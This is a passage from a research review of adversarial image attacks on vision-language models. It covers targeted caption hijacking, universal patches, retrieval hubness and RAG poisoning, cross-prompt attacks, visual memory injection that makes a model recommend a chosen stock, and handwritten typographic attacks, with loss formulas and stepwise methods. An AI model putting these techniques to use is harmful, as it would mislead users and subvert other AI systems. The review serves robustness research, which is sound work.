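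$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,d}\big[L(f_{\mathrm{PDA}}(x+\delta;\,p,d),\,y)\big]$$

Here $p$ stands for the paraphrases and $d$ for the decompositions, and the attacker estimates the average from random samples.

| Attack averages over | VQA v2, no defense | VQA v2, PDA | ImageNet-D, no defense | ImageNet-D, PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary PGD) | 45 | 75 | 25 | 57 |
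| Paraphrases | 41 | 72 | 20 | 53 |
| Decompositions | 40 | 70 | 23 | 55 |
| Both | 42 | 74 | 21 | 54 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched attacker does not fully explain PDA's gains. But the best adaptive attack already brings PDA down to 70% on VQA v2, level with FARE, and judging by the results, probably none of these attacks came close to the worst possible perturbation.

The clearest sign is in the columns without a defense. Ordinary PGD attacks the exact question that the undefended model receives, so a thorough search should do at least as much damage as one spread over many other questions. But all three averaged attacks did more damage than PGD. Averaging over both sources of randomness matches the full defense most closely, yet it hurt PDA less on VQA v2 than averaging over either one alone. Some of these differences may be noise, which is hard to judge because the paper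 doesn't state the number of test images. It also doesn't state the number of PGD steps.

Results from other researchers support the same conclusion. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the same LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQA v2 with the same budget of 2/255. They used a staged APGD attack like that of Malik and colleagues, ending with attempts to induce specific wrong answers. The undefended model fell to 2.9%, compared with 44.5% in the PDA paper. TeCoA scored between 33.8% and 41.0% and FARE between 34.9% and 40.7%, depending on the budget used in training, whereas both score near 70% in the PDA paper. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the clean scores also differ (74.5% in *Robust CLIP* and 86.2% in the PDA paper), but that difference is far too small to explain the gap under attack.

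PDA's stability at larger budgets is also less reassuring because the undefended model's accuracy fell little too. On VQA v2, PDA's accuracy fell from 75% at 2/255 to 72% at 8/255, while the undefended model's fell from 45% to 39%. The attack by Malik and colleagues, by contrast, reduced a standard LLaVA's score to zero. For CLIP-type models, *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports that existing training-free defences degrade sharply as attacks strengthen.

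Gradients don't pass through a majority vote or through a helper model that exchanges only text, and Xu and colleagues don't explain how their adaptive attack got around this. The atomic questions also have their own correct answers, which differ from the answer $y$ to the original question. An attacker could avoid both difficulties by choosing a consistent false scene. To turn the T-shirt into jeans, the attacker would generate many atomic questions, write down the answers that would be correct for a picture of jeans, and search for a perturbation that makes all of them likely, so that the votes agree on jeans.

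Chain-of-thought reasoning gave LLaVA some protection against image attacks, but much less when the attack was tailored to it. Wang and colleagues tested the model on A-OKVQA, whose questions require common sense as well as the image, using only questions it answered correctly when it reasoned first. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and up to 200 steps. An attack on the final answer left accuracy at 0.7% when the model answered directly and 36.2% when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues then added a loss term that pushed the model to skip the reasoning and start with "The answer is". Accuracy fell to 12.0%, although the prompt still asked for reasoning.

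## The view that the altered image prevails: targeted attacks on captioning and retrieval

Much of the evidence that an altered image can override clean text comes from captioning and retrieval. Rewording a question can disrupt a perturbation that the attacker fitted to the original wording, but captioning and retrieval offer much less opportunity for this. A captioning prompt is either a generic instruction or empty, and in retrieval the text is a fixed vector that the attacker can move the image's embedding toward or away from.

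### Making a captioner write a chosen sentence

This line of work began with Show-and-Fool, an attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues presented in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017). It targeted Show-and-Tell, a captioning model in which a convolutional network turns the image into a vector and a recurrent network writes the caption one word at a time. The user supplies no text, so the only thing on the language side that could counter the altered image is what the model has learned about how captions are usually worded.

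Forcing a model to produce a whole sentence differs from changing a class label. With a 1,000-label classifier, the attacker needs to make one of 1,000 scores the largest. A captioner picks each word from its whole vocabulary, and each choice depends on the words before it. If an attack had an independent 90% chance of getting each word of a ten-word caption right, it would produce the complete caption only about 35% of the time. Captions also have no clear boundary between right and wrong, because many different sentences can describe the same picture correctly.

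Show-and-Fool therefore makes the target word win at every position. Let $z_t^{(k)}$ be the model's raw score for word $k$ at position $t$, and let $S_1,\dots,S_N$ be the target caption, including its start and end symbols. The loss is

$$\sum_{t=2}^{N-1}\max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{k\ne S_t} z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

The inner difference is negative once the target word outscores all the others. When the target word leads by the margin $\kappa$, its term stops changing, and the attack focuses on words that have not yet reached that margin. The attacker feeds the model the preceding words of the target caption while computing the scores. The full objective adds the squared size of the perturbation, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack.

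The target captions were ones the model had written for other photographs, so it was able to produce them. The attack made the model output the exact target caption for 95.8% of 1,000 COCO images. In one case, the model captioned a photograph of a stop sign by a road as a brown teddy bear on a bed. If the images were 299 by 299 pixels, the usual size for this network, the attack typically changed pixel values by about half of one of the 255 brightness levels.

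A second version requires only that certain keywords appear somewhere in the caption. For keywords $K_1,\dots,K_M$, the loss takes the best position for each:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min_{t}\ \max\Big\{-\kappa,\ \max_{k\ne K_j} z_t^{(k)}-z_t^{(K_j)}\Big\}$$

The attack has no target sentence to feed in, so it starts from the model's original caption and replaces it with the current output every five steps. Two keywords can also compete for the same position, as "dog" and "cat" might after "A", so the attack heavily penalizes any position that another keyword already holds. It succeeded in 97.1% of cases with one keyword, 97.5% with two and 96.0% with three. In one example, the model captioned an altered photograph of a cake "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee."

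Chen and colleagues also attacked only the image classifier inside the captioner. Two standard attacks changed the classifier's label to the chosen one every time, but the captions mentioned the chosen object, or a broader category containing it, in only 34.5% and 22.4% of cases. The captioner takes its input from an earlier, internal layer of the classifier instead of the label, which explains these low rates better than the language model correcting the error. In *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues set out to learn whether language context makes such systems more resistant. They altered images so that this internal layer resembled that of a target image, without using the language model, and report much higher success than with attacks on the label.

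The altered images also worked on a second captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, but needed larger perturbations. At about ten times the size used in the main test, the second model's captions had a word-overlap score of 0.53 with the target and 0.34 with its own original captions. The two models' captions for the same unaltered image scored 0.65, so the transferred attack was fairly close to the best result one could expect. The models shared a vision architecture and training data, so this was an easier case than attacking a closed commercial model.

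### Fixing only some of the words

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning with Latent Variables*, let the attacker specify words at particular positions and leave the rest blank. The attack must then raise the total probability of every caption that fits the pattern. With $S_O$ for the fixed words and $S_H$ for the blanks,

$$P(S_O\mid x+\delta)=\sum_{S_H}P(S_O,S_H\mid x+\delta)$$

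The sum over every way of filling the blanks has far too many terms to compute, so the researchers kept only the three most likely words for each blank. Their main method alternates between estimating those words and adjusting the image. A second method fills the blanks with the model's most likely completion and pushes the desired pattern's score above that of its strongest competitor.

The experiments covered 5,000 targets on each of three captioners. The table gives the main method's success rate in percent. Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST (trained with reinforcement learning) use the image when generating each word, while Show-and-Tell uses it only at the start.

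| What the attacker fixes | Show-Attend-and-Tell | SCST | Show-and-Tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The complete caption | 99.3 | 99.2 | 44.0 |
| All but one word | 91.5 | 91.7 | 50.3 |
| All but two words | 75.9 | 74.4 | 40.9 |
| All but three words | 56.0 | 51.8 | 34.1 |
| One word | 89.1 | 63.4 | 46.1 |
| Three words | 89.2 | 78.4 | 49.6 |

The first two models are harder to attack when they generate some of the words themselves, but this does not mean that those words help them describe the image correctly. The test requires each fixed word at an exact position, so an attack can count as a failure even when the caption contains all the attacker's words, because one has shifted. Show-and-Fool's keyword attack allowed any position and succeeded at least 96% of the time. The second method also did better with three blanks, reaching 75.3% on Show-Attend-and-Tell, so part of the drop comes from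 the search method.

Show-and-Tell's lower scores are more relevant to the role of text. Xu and colleagues attribute them to the model using the image only once. The attack succeeds less often on later words, where the model depends more on the words it has already generated. A captioner that relies less on the image may be harder to steer, though it also has less chance to capture visual detail. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because Show-and-Tell used a different vision network, and the same method reached 71.3% on another trained copy of the model with different settings.

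That second test included Show-and-Fool, which had a success rate of only 65.9%. In the original study, Chen and colleagues searched for the best balance between success and perturbation size for each image, whereas Xu and colleagues used the same fixed balance for every image. The original 95.8% therefore depends on tuning the attack to each image, which a real attacker can do.

The language the models had learned did limit the form of their captions. When the researchers tried passive sentences as targets, only Show-Attend-and-Tell produced them, and none of the three models produced sentences with relative clauses. Most training captions were simple active sentences. An attacker could make the models write something false about the picture, as long as it sounded like an ordinary caption.

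### Newer captioning models

Multimodal chat models have much stronger language models, but a captioning prompt gives them little information about the image. Malik and colleagues ran a targeted whole-model attack on LLaVA with 10,000 steps of APGD, using 25 COCO images and three target captions for each. With the standard CLIP encoder, the success rate approached 100% at both 4/255 and 8/255. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the larger language model provided no useful protection against a thorough attack.

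With a less thorough attack, causing any error was much easier than causing a particular one. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the vision encoders of four newer open models. They moved each image's vectors towards those of a randomly chosen target image in 50 steps, then asked the model for a one-sentence description. The description matched the target image between 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the model and budget. When they aimed only to move the vectors away from the original, the descriptions changed meaning in at least 93% of cases, even at the smallest budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

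The 2% figure is for Phi-3.5-Vision, which Zini and colleagues call highly robust to targeted attacks. The attack's success rate against it did not rise when the budget quadrupled, and the rate against Granite-Vision peaked at the middle budget. Like the tests by Fox and colleagues, these results suggest that the search missed stronger attacks that were possible. Phi-3.5-Vision was among the models that gave a wrong description at least 93% of the time under the untargeted attack.

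### One patch for every image

The attacks above compute a new perturbation for each photograph. Parekh (2026), in *CaptionFool*, prepares one change in advance and applies it to any image. The target is BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, whose vision encoder divides the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The attack works as follows:

1. Run a small batch of photographs through the model and record which squares receive the most attention, the weight that the encoder gives each part of the image.
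2. Choose the few squares that rank highly in the most photographs.
3. Adjust the pixels in those squares, keeping them the same for every photograph, so that the model becomes more likely to write "a picture of a" followed by the target word. An extra term in the loss draws more attention to the squares.
4. Paste the finished squares into new images at the same positions.

Parekh built each attack on 20 photographs from the Flickr collection and tested it on 50 from COCO. With seven of the model's 577 patches changed, about 1.2% of the image, average success was 94% for harmless words, 96% for offensive words and 95% for offensive slang that keyword filters may miss. With three patches changed, it was between 46% and 61%.

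The target captions differ only in their last word or words, although the paper calls them arbitrary. In one example, the target is "bottle" and the caption describes a person on a motorcycle with a bottle. Success therefore appears to mean that the caption contains the chosen word, which is closer to Show-and-Fool's keyword attack than to its exact-sentence attack. Parekh's attack needs full access to the model, and Parekh tested it only on BLIP.

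The perturbation budget limits how much each color value may change, but not how many values change. A patch attack changes few pixels but can replace their values completely. The patch is usually visible, although a viewer may take it for a sticker or a damaged part of the image.

Seven patches allow less than half the total change of 8/255 spread over the whole image, so their position matters. Attention helps the attacker because it lets one part of the image influence the encoder's output for all the others. When Parekh scattered the changes over single pixels, comparable success required altering 25–35% of the image. A defense designed for either patches or faint changes to every pixel may not stop the other.

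### How a fixed text vector loses the ranking

In retrieval with a dual encoder, an image-only attack changes the image's vector but not the text's. Suppose a search system holds two captions, A ("a dog on a beach") and B ("a plate of pasta"), and represents each caption and image as a two-dimensional vector of length 1. Real models use hundreds of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. The cosine similarity of two vectors of length 1 is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates.

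| Image | Image vector | Similarity to A = (1, 0) | Similarity to B = (0.6, 0.8) | Top caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph, unaltered | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.80 | A |
| Dog photograph, attacked | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.96 | B |

For the attacked image, the similarity to B is $0.8\times0.6+0.6\times0.8=0.96$. The attack has turned the image vector by about 21 degrees and reversed the ranking. Half of that turn would have produced a tie. In general, the system prefers A when

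$$f(x)\cdot(g(t_A)-g(t_B))>0$$

so the two text vectors define a boundary, and the attacker has to push the image vector across it. The direction to push is $g(t_B)-g(t_A)$, which the attacker can compute from the captions. The clean text has become part of the instructions for the attack.

Real models leave more room for this than the example does, because their true pairs match less closely. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and sounds in one vector space. Average similarity was 0.29 between images and their correct labels and 0.09 between randomly mismatched pairs. Perturbations of 1/255 raised the similarity to the wrong label to 0.57, and perturbations of 16/255 raised it to 0.96, so the altered images matched false labels far more closely than ordinary images matched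 true ones. The model chose the attacker's label for 93% of images at 1/255 and for all of them from 4/255 upwards. An attack that could only query Amazon's closed Titan model succeeded on 30% of attempts, and starting from images altered to fool open models raised this to 42%.

A single patch can disrupt retrieval for a whole collection. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) placed the same 38-by-38-pixel patch in the corner of every image, covering 3% of the image. For one version of CLIP, recall at 1 on the Flickr30k test set fell from 78.6% to 0.5% when searching for captions and from 58.8% to 3.7% when searching for images. Unlike joint attacks such as Co-Attack, this attack left the text unchanged. The losses are much larger than Cui and colleagues found for LLaVA's caption retrieval.

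To make an image retrieve the wrong caption, the attacker only has to move that image across a boundary, but to make a caption retrieve the wrong image, the attacker must change how the images rank against each other. If every image moves away from its caption in a similar way, their ranking may stay the same. Zheng and colleagues use this to explain why one version of their patch left another CLIP model with 1.6% recall when retrieving captions but 25.9% when retrieving images. A patch built for both directions reduced both figures to about 0.1%.

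They also suggest that classification with fewer categories is harder to attack, because there are fewer boundaries nearby. Their patch reduced that CLIP model's accuracy to 10.7% on a dataset with ten classes and 0.12% on ImageNet, which has 1,000. Random guessing would score 10% and 0.1%, so in this case having fewer classes raised the score but gave no real protection.

### One image for thousands of queries

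An attacker can spread spam with a single image that appears in response to many searches. *Towards Making a Trojan-horse Attack on Text-to-Image Retrieval* (2022) hid the perturbation in an advertisement's QR code so that the advertisement would rank highly for a chosen word, such as "cow". *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) used 100 random captions to build one altered image that ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions. No unaltered image ranked first for more than 102.

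The attacker never saw most of those captions, so keeping a query secret gives little protection. One likely reason the attack works is that captions and their correct images have low similarity. In the two-caption example, a vector halfway between A and B has a similarity of 0.89 to each. If the correct image for each caption scores only about 0.3, as in ImageBind, a well-placed image can outscore both correct images.

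Retrieval can also determine what text a chat model receives. In multimodal retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up documents or captioned images and adds them to the prompt. *HV-Attack* (2025) alters the user's image so that its vector moves away from its caption and towards another image's caption, which can lead the system to retrieve the wrong material. *FAIRP* (2026) alters images in the stored collection to change their ranking but leaves their paired text unchanged. An attacker may therefore influence which text enters the prompt without altering any of it.

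### How much text these tasks supply

Defenders of clean text can reply that these experiments barely test whether it protects a model. Show-and-Tell receives no text from the user, and LLaVA's instruction to describe the image contains no information about the image's content. Neither model has text that could contradict the altered image, so the failures don't show that a true description, or a question with useful context, would also fail to protect the model.

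Retrieval involves more informative text than captioning, but CLIP can't use that text to correct the image because it encodes the two separately and compares them only at the end. An accurate caption can still rank below an inaccurate one, because CLIP scores it as a candidate rather than using it as evidence about the photograph. A chat model that receives the same caption in its prompt could, in principle, detect that it conflicts with the altered image.

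The reply limits what the results prove, but targeted attacks make the protective view harder to defend. An untargeted attack may leave the language model with confused image features, and a true sentence can then supply the missing information. A targeted attack supplies features that match a coherent false scene well enough to produce a fluent caption. Cui and colleagues used untargeted attacks on the encoder when they added a sentence describing the correct object, so the sentence did not compete with a scene the attacker had chosen. A direct test would put a true description of the photograph in LLaVA's prompt and run the targeted caption attack twice, once with an attacker who knows the description and once with one who doesn't.

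## Image perturbations that work whatever question is asked

An attacker who posts an altered image online usually can't know what people will ask a chat model about it. If a perturbation worked only with the question used to compute it, this uncertainty would protect the model without any effort by the defender. In early attacks on visual question answering, the attacker knew the question.

### Attacks on a known question

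In *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017), Xu, Chen and colleagues attacked two models, MCB and N2NMN, that chose their answers from a fixed list. MCB passed every question through the same network, while N2NMN assembled a different network for each question. The attacker picked a question and a wrong answer, then searched for a small change to the image that produced that answer. The attack always succeeded against both models in 100 hand-picked cases where the wrong answer suited the question. It succeeded about 95% of the time across 30,000 other cases.

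The researchers tested whether using attention made the models harder to fool, and found that the perturbation could redirect the attention too. In one example, both models attended to a street sign instead of a stop sign and identified it as a one-way sign. The models calculate attention from both the image and the question, so an attacker who controls the image has some control over the attention.

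The question limited which answers the attacker could produce. When the chosen answer belonged to a different type of question, such as a color in reply to "how many", the attack's success rate fell to 7.8% for MCB and 4.6% for N2NMN. The choice of image hardly mattered. In a test with ten question-answer pairs and 5,000 images, nine pairs worked with every image and one worked with none.

This limit protects against implausible answers but not against wrong ones. When the researchers tried to make MCB answer "partly" to "What animal is next to the man?", its most likely answer was "yes", with a probability of 4.2%. The attack missed its target, but "yes" doesn't answer the question either. An attacker who wants to mislead someone would choose a plausible answer anyway.

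### Attacking without the real questions

QAVA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, is a question-agnostic attack, meaning that the attacker doesn't know the questions in advance. Its main target is InstructBLIP, whose Q-Former combines the question with the vision encoder's features and passes 32 vectors to the language model. QAVA works as follows:

1. Draw some questions at random from the 214,354 in the VQA v2 validation set, ignoring what the image shows. A photograph of a kitchen might be paired with a question about a bus.
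2. Record the Q-Former's output for the original image with each question.
3. Add a little random noise to the image. Without it, the original and altered outputs would be identical, and the gradient of their squared difference would be zero.
4. Run the altered image through the Q-Former with the same questions and measure how far the outputs have moved from the recorded ones.
5. Change the pixels to increase that distance, within the perturbation budget, and repeat from step 4.

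In symbols, with $f$ for the vision encoder, $Q$ for the Q-Former and $t_1,\dots,t_N$ for the random questions, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{32\cdot 768}\,\big\|Q(f(x+\delta),t_j)-Q(f(x),t_j)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacker needs neither the real questions nor any correct answers, and never runs the language model.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on 32 images with 50 questions each, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They ran whole-model attacks for comparison. The table shows InstructBLIP's VQA v2 scores, where "other" covers open questions that don't ask for a number.

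| Questions used in the attack | Loss | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 78.0 | 94.3 | 69.7 | 67.0 |
| The 50 real questions | Whole model | 42.4 | 71.1 | 50.6 | 17.6 |
| 1 random question | Whole model | 62.8 | 85.7 | 60.1 | 45.2 |
| 25 random questions | Whole model | 54.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 33.7 |
| The 50 real questions | Q-Former | 44.4 | 73.8 | 44.0 | 21.1 |
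| 1 random question | Q-Former | 45.7 | 75.6 | 46.3 | 21.7 |
| 25 random questions | Q-Former | 44.1 | 73.3 | 46.6 | 20.2 |

A whole-model attack lowers the score by about 12 points less when the attacker doesn't know the question, even if the attacker uses 25 random questions instead. With the Q-Former loss, not knowing the question makes almost no difference. This was also true on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. InstructBLIP's score there fell from 33.1 to 10.5 when a whole-model attacker knew each question, and to 10.7 under QAVA.

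### Why the Q-Former loss works better

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Q-Former is the more vulnerable part of the model, and that attacking through the language model is less effective because it has so many parameters. But the Q-Former loss has a clear advantage over the language model loss only when the questions used in the attack differ from those in the test. When the attacker knows the real questions, the two losses do about the same damage.

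A better explanation is that the two losses reward different changes. A whole-model attack with a random question only needs to change the answer to that question. If the question is about the color of a bus and the photograph shows a kitchen, the attack can change the answer about the bus and leave the features of the stove usable. The Q-Former loss rewards changes to any of the 24,576 numbers in the Q-Former's output, so an attack that uses it also damages information needed to answer other questions.

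The random questions seem to contribute little. With the Q-Former loss, using 25 of them instead of one lowers the score by less than two points. Questions that another model wrote about each image work only slightly better, with a score of 43.3. Zhang and colleagues say they can't explain why irrelevant questions are so effective.

BLIP-2's Q-Former never receives the question, so the random questions cannot affect QAVA's loss. The attack still cut BLIP-2's score from 45.6 to 19.2 with one language model and from 62.1 to 32.3 with another. QAVA therefore probably works by corrupting the image features broadly, whatever the question. InstructBLIP brings in the question at the Q-Former, which is too late to prevent this.

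### Transfer to other models and to captioning

Zhang and colleagues computed QAVA images using questions, but the images also make captions worse. An attack using ten random questions and the Q-Former loss reduced InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 16.9. An attack using the same number of questions and the whole-model loss reduced it only to 71.4.

The attack transfers well between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which use the same type of vision encoder. Images computed on InstructBLIP reduced the score of one version of BLIP-2 to 20.2, almost as low as the 19.2 from attacking that model directly. MiniGPT-4 also uses this type of encoder, and its caption score fell from 89.7 to between 12.9 and 18.0, depending on the version of InstructBLIP used to compute the attack.

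LLaVA, which uses a different CLIP encoder, lost much less. Its VQA v2 score fell from 78.3 to between 64 and 69, even when the attack used two standard techniques for improving transfer, and its caption score fell from 116.9 to between 80 and 87. Changing the task from answering questions to writing captions therefore protected the models much less than changing the vision encoder did.

### Prompts that resist the image

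*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* introduced the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which tries to make the model give one chosen reply, such as "unknown", to every prompt. This is a stricter goal than QAVA's, which is to get any wrong answer.

The simplest approach is to compute the perturbation with several prompts at once. CroPA also makes those prompts resist the attack. A language model represents each prompt as a set of vectors, and CroPA adjusts these vectors to make the chosen reply less likely while it adjusts the image to make the reply more likely:

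$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\eta}\ L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,p+\eta,\,T)$$

Here $T$ is the chosen reply and $\eta$ is the change to the prompt's vectors. The attacker usually updates the image several times for each update to the prompt. After the search, the attacker discards $\eta$, and users type ordinary prompts. The altered vectors don't have to correspond to any real sentence, so during the search they can counteract the image in more varied ways than rewording alone could. The method is therefore a natural test for defenses such as PDA that rely on new wording.

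The table gives the percentage of replies from OpenFlamingo, an open model, that were exactly "unknown" at 16/255. General questions are ones that could apply to any image, such as whether it shows a bridge.

| Prompts used in the attack | General questions | Questions about the specific image | Classification | Captioning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | 39 | 21 | 5 | 22 |
| Ten | 67 | 86 | 64 | 31 | 62 |
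| Ten, with CroPA | 92 | 98 | 70 | 34 | 74 |

Using ten prompts instead of one nearly tripled the success rate, but using 50 ordinary prompts brought no further gain. CroPA succeeded most often on questions about the specific image, so a more specific question gave no extra protection.

Any reply other than the exact target counts as a failure, so the low success rate for captioning doesn't mean that the captions were correct. In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main result, with an average success rate of 77% for CroPA and 29% for the attack optimized on one prompt. They then improved the starting point of the search by generating a picture of the target text and first altering the image so that the vision encoder's output resembled its output for that picture. On BLIP-2, this raised CroPA's average success from 80% to 92% and its captioning success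 from 61% to 95%. CroPA's lower success on captions with that model was therefore largely due to a limit of the search rather than protection from the prompt.

An answer's plausibility also seems to matter less than it did for the 2017 models. CroPA made OpenFlamingo reply "metaphor" 87% of the time and "not sure" 55% of the time, although "not sure" is a much more natural reply. The comparison with the older models is loose because they chose answers from a fixed list, while OpenFlamingo generates its own text.

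Getting an exact reply from an unfamiliar model is much harder. CroPA's success rate was near zero when images were transferred between models with very different designs, and only about 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP.

### Letting the question select the effect

An attacker can also make the effect of an altered image depend on the question. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this to protect privacy. Their method, ProAda, alters a photograph so that a model will not answer questions about private details, such as the name on a driver's license, but will still answer general ones, such as whether the picture shows a building.

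ProAda combines two losses. One pushes the model's answers to private questions towards "unknown", and the other keeps its answers to general questions close to the originals. As in CroPA, the search also changes the private prompts to counteract the attack. A simple classifier rejects any change that makes a private prompt look like a general one, since the two losses would then conflict.

The test used BLIP-2, 200 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The model replied "unknown" to 93.0% of private questions and kept its original answer, or a very similar one, for 92.4% of general questions. The search for the perturbations had used only 20% of the private questions and 5% of the general ones, so the effect extended to many new questions. CroPA perturbations computed with private questions alone blocked 91.3% of private questions but preserved only 55.3% of the general answers.

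The figures for general questions may be too high. The researchers counted an answer as preserved if its BERTScore, a similarity measure based on a language model's word vectors, was above 0.9. Opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" can have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. Even CroPA images meant to produce "unknown" for both kinds of question preserved 43.1% of general answers by this measure, which seems high for such an attack.

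ProAda is also fragile. It blocked 93.0% of private questions, but only 62.0% after the image was rotated. Images computed for BLIP-2 changed LLaVA-1.5's answers to only about 10% of private questions.

Schlarmann and Hein's *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in newer models, including Qwen3-VL, at 8/255. A model given one of the altered images answers normally until the user raises a topic the attacker chose. When the user asks which stock to buy, for example, the model recommends GameStop. The attack could still work after 25 unrelated exchanges and more than 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and it worked only slightly less often when the user reworded the question. Success varied by model and topic, and Qwen3-VL was generally more robust than its predecessor.

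The extra conversation protected the model only against a simpler attack, which computed the image for the stock question alone. That attack failed almost completely after the first exchange. The full method succeeds because its search includes conversations of different lengths, along with a harmless first question that the model must answer normally.

In both ProAda and the conversation attack, clean text determines whether the attack has a visible effect, but it doesn't remove the perturbation's influence. Someone who checks a suspicious image by asking a few harmless questions could get correct answers and wrongly conclude that it is safe.

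### Whether questions about other content are safe

These results weaken the claim that an attack on one thing in an image doesn't affect answers about the rest. When Zhang and colleagues attacked InstructBLIP using one known question per image, its score across all 50 questions fell from 78.0 to 57.1, nearly 60% of the drop caused by attacking all 50 at once. Many other answers were unaffected, but the damage clearly extended beyond the attacked question.

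The best evidence for the claim comes from a baseline in the ProAda study. Bai and colleagues computed a perturbation with several private questions, without CroPA's resisting prompts or any loss to protect general answers. It blocked 84.0% of private questions and preserved 82.0% of general answers, though the same doubts about BERTScore apply. An attack can therefore leave many unrelated answers intact without being designed to. A defender can't rely on this, because an attacker who wants broader damage can use a method such as QAVA.

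QAVA with 25 random questions lowered InstructBLIP's score by 22% on yes/no questions and by 70% on "other" questions. The gap probably arises because yes/no answers are easier to guess. Cui and colleagues interpreted a similar pattern as a sign that attacks leave peripheral content intact, but that explanation fits QAVA less well because QAVA has no target object, and so no separate periphery.

InstructBLIP lost nearly half of its advantage over the 50% guessing rate on yes/no questions. A version with a different language model, FlanT5-XL, lost almost all of it. Its score fell from 91.3 to 55.4 with ten random questions.

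## Misleading words placed inside the image

A typographic attack adds readable words to an image to mislead the model, such as a note saying "taxi" next to a clock to make the model report a taxi. It counts as an image-only attack because the user's text stays clean and the misleading words reach the model through the vision encoder. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the model, and may need only a pen and a sticky note.

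### How written words mix with objects in CLIP

Goh and colleagues described the attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod. CLIP's training probably encouraged this, since captions on the internet often repeat words that appear in the picture. In *QuISE* (2026), Lu, Yin and Huang credit a 2022 study by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau with tracing the problem to the image encoder, which entangles written and visual concepts.

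*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined where information about a written word appears in the summary vector that CLIP's image encoder builds up over many layers. The researchers wrote a wrong class name on each image, then trained two simple classifiers on the summary vector at every layer, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually. Accuracy on the word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

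CLIP's final image vector represents both the object and the word written in the image. A trained classifier can separate the two, but CLIP's similarity score can't, because a picture of a taxi and a picture of the word "taxi" both move the vector towards the text "a photo of a taxi".

### How often handwritten labels fool models

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The set covers 660 objects and 206 words. They also made two altered versions of each photograph, one with the writing covered in the note's color and one with the same word added back digitally in a standard font. The three versions are otherwise the same, so differences in accuracy come from the writing.

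Each model chooses between two labels, the object and the written word. CLIP-type models choose by similarity, and chat models answer a multiple-choice question. In the journal version, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) say they varied the order of the options for chat models. Guessing would score 50%, so a model that scores lower follows the writing more often than the object. The clean text makes the attack easier here because it offers the attacker's word as a possible answer.

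Misleading handwritten words lowered the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points, and digital words lowered it by 36. The project's web page, BLISS's *Real-world Typographic Attack* (2025), gives the handwriting figure as 26% rather than 26 percentage points. The two measures are close because most of the models score nearly 100% without the writing.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a reliable substitute for handwriting. The two tend to fool models on the same images. Among CLIP-type models with clean accuracy above 90%, handwriting succeeded on an average of 359 images, and digital words succeeded on 341 of those. But digital words also succeeded on another 154 images, so tests that use them overstate the danger of handwriting to these models. The two were about equally effective against chat models.

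Training data also caused large differences that are not visible in the average. One encoder design scored from 68% to 92% on the handwritten images, depending on its training dataset. Thirteen models trained on relatively small datasets lost almost nothing, probably because they had never learned to read. Without them, the average loss would be about 30 points.

### What the language model adds

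The table shows the percent accuracy of some chat models from the same study. "B" stands for billions of parameters. The first row shows the CLIP encoder used in all the listed LLaVA models, tested on its own.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's CLIP encoder alone | 99.2 | 33.9 | 26.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
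| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2 | 58.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1 | 52.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4 | 81.7 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9 | 71.0 | 74.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 | 94.6 |

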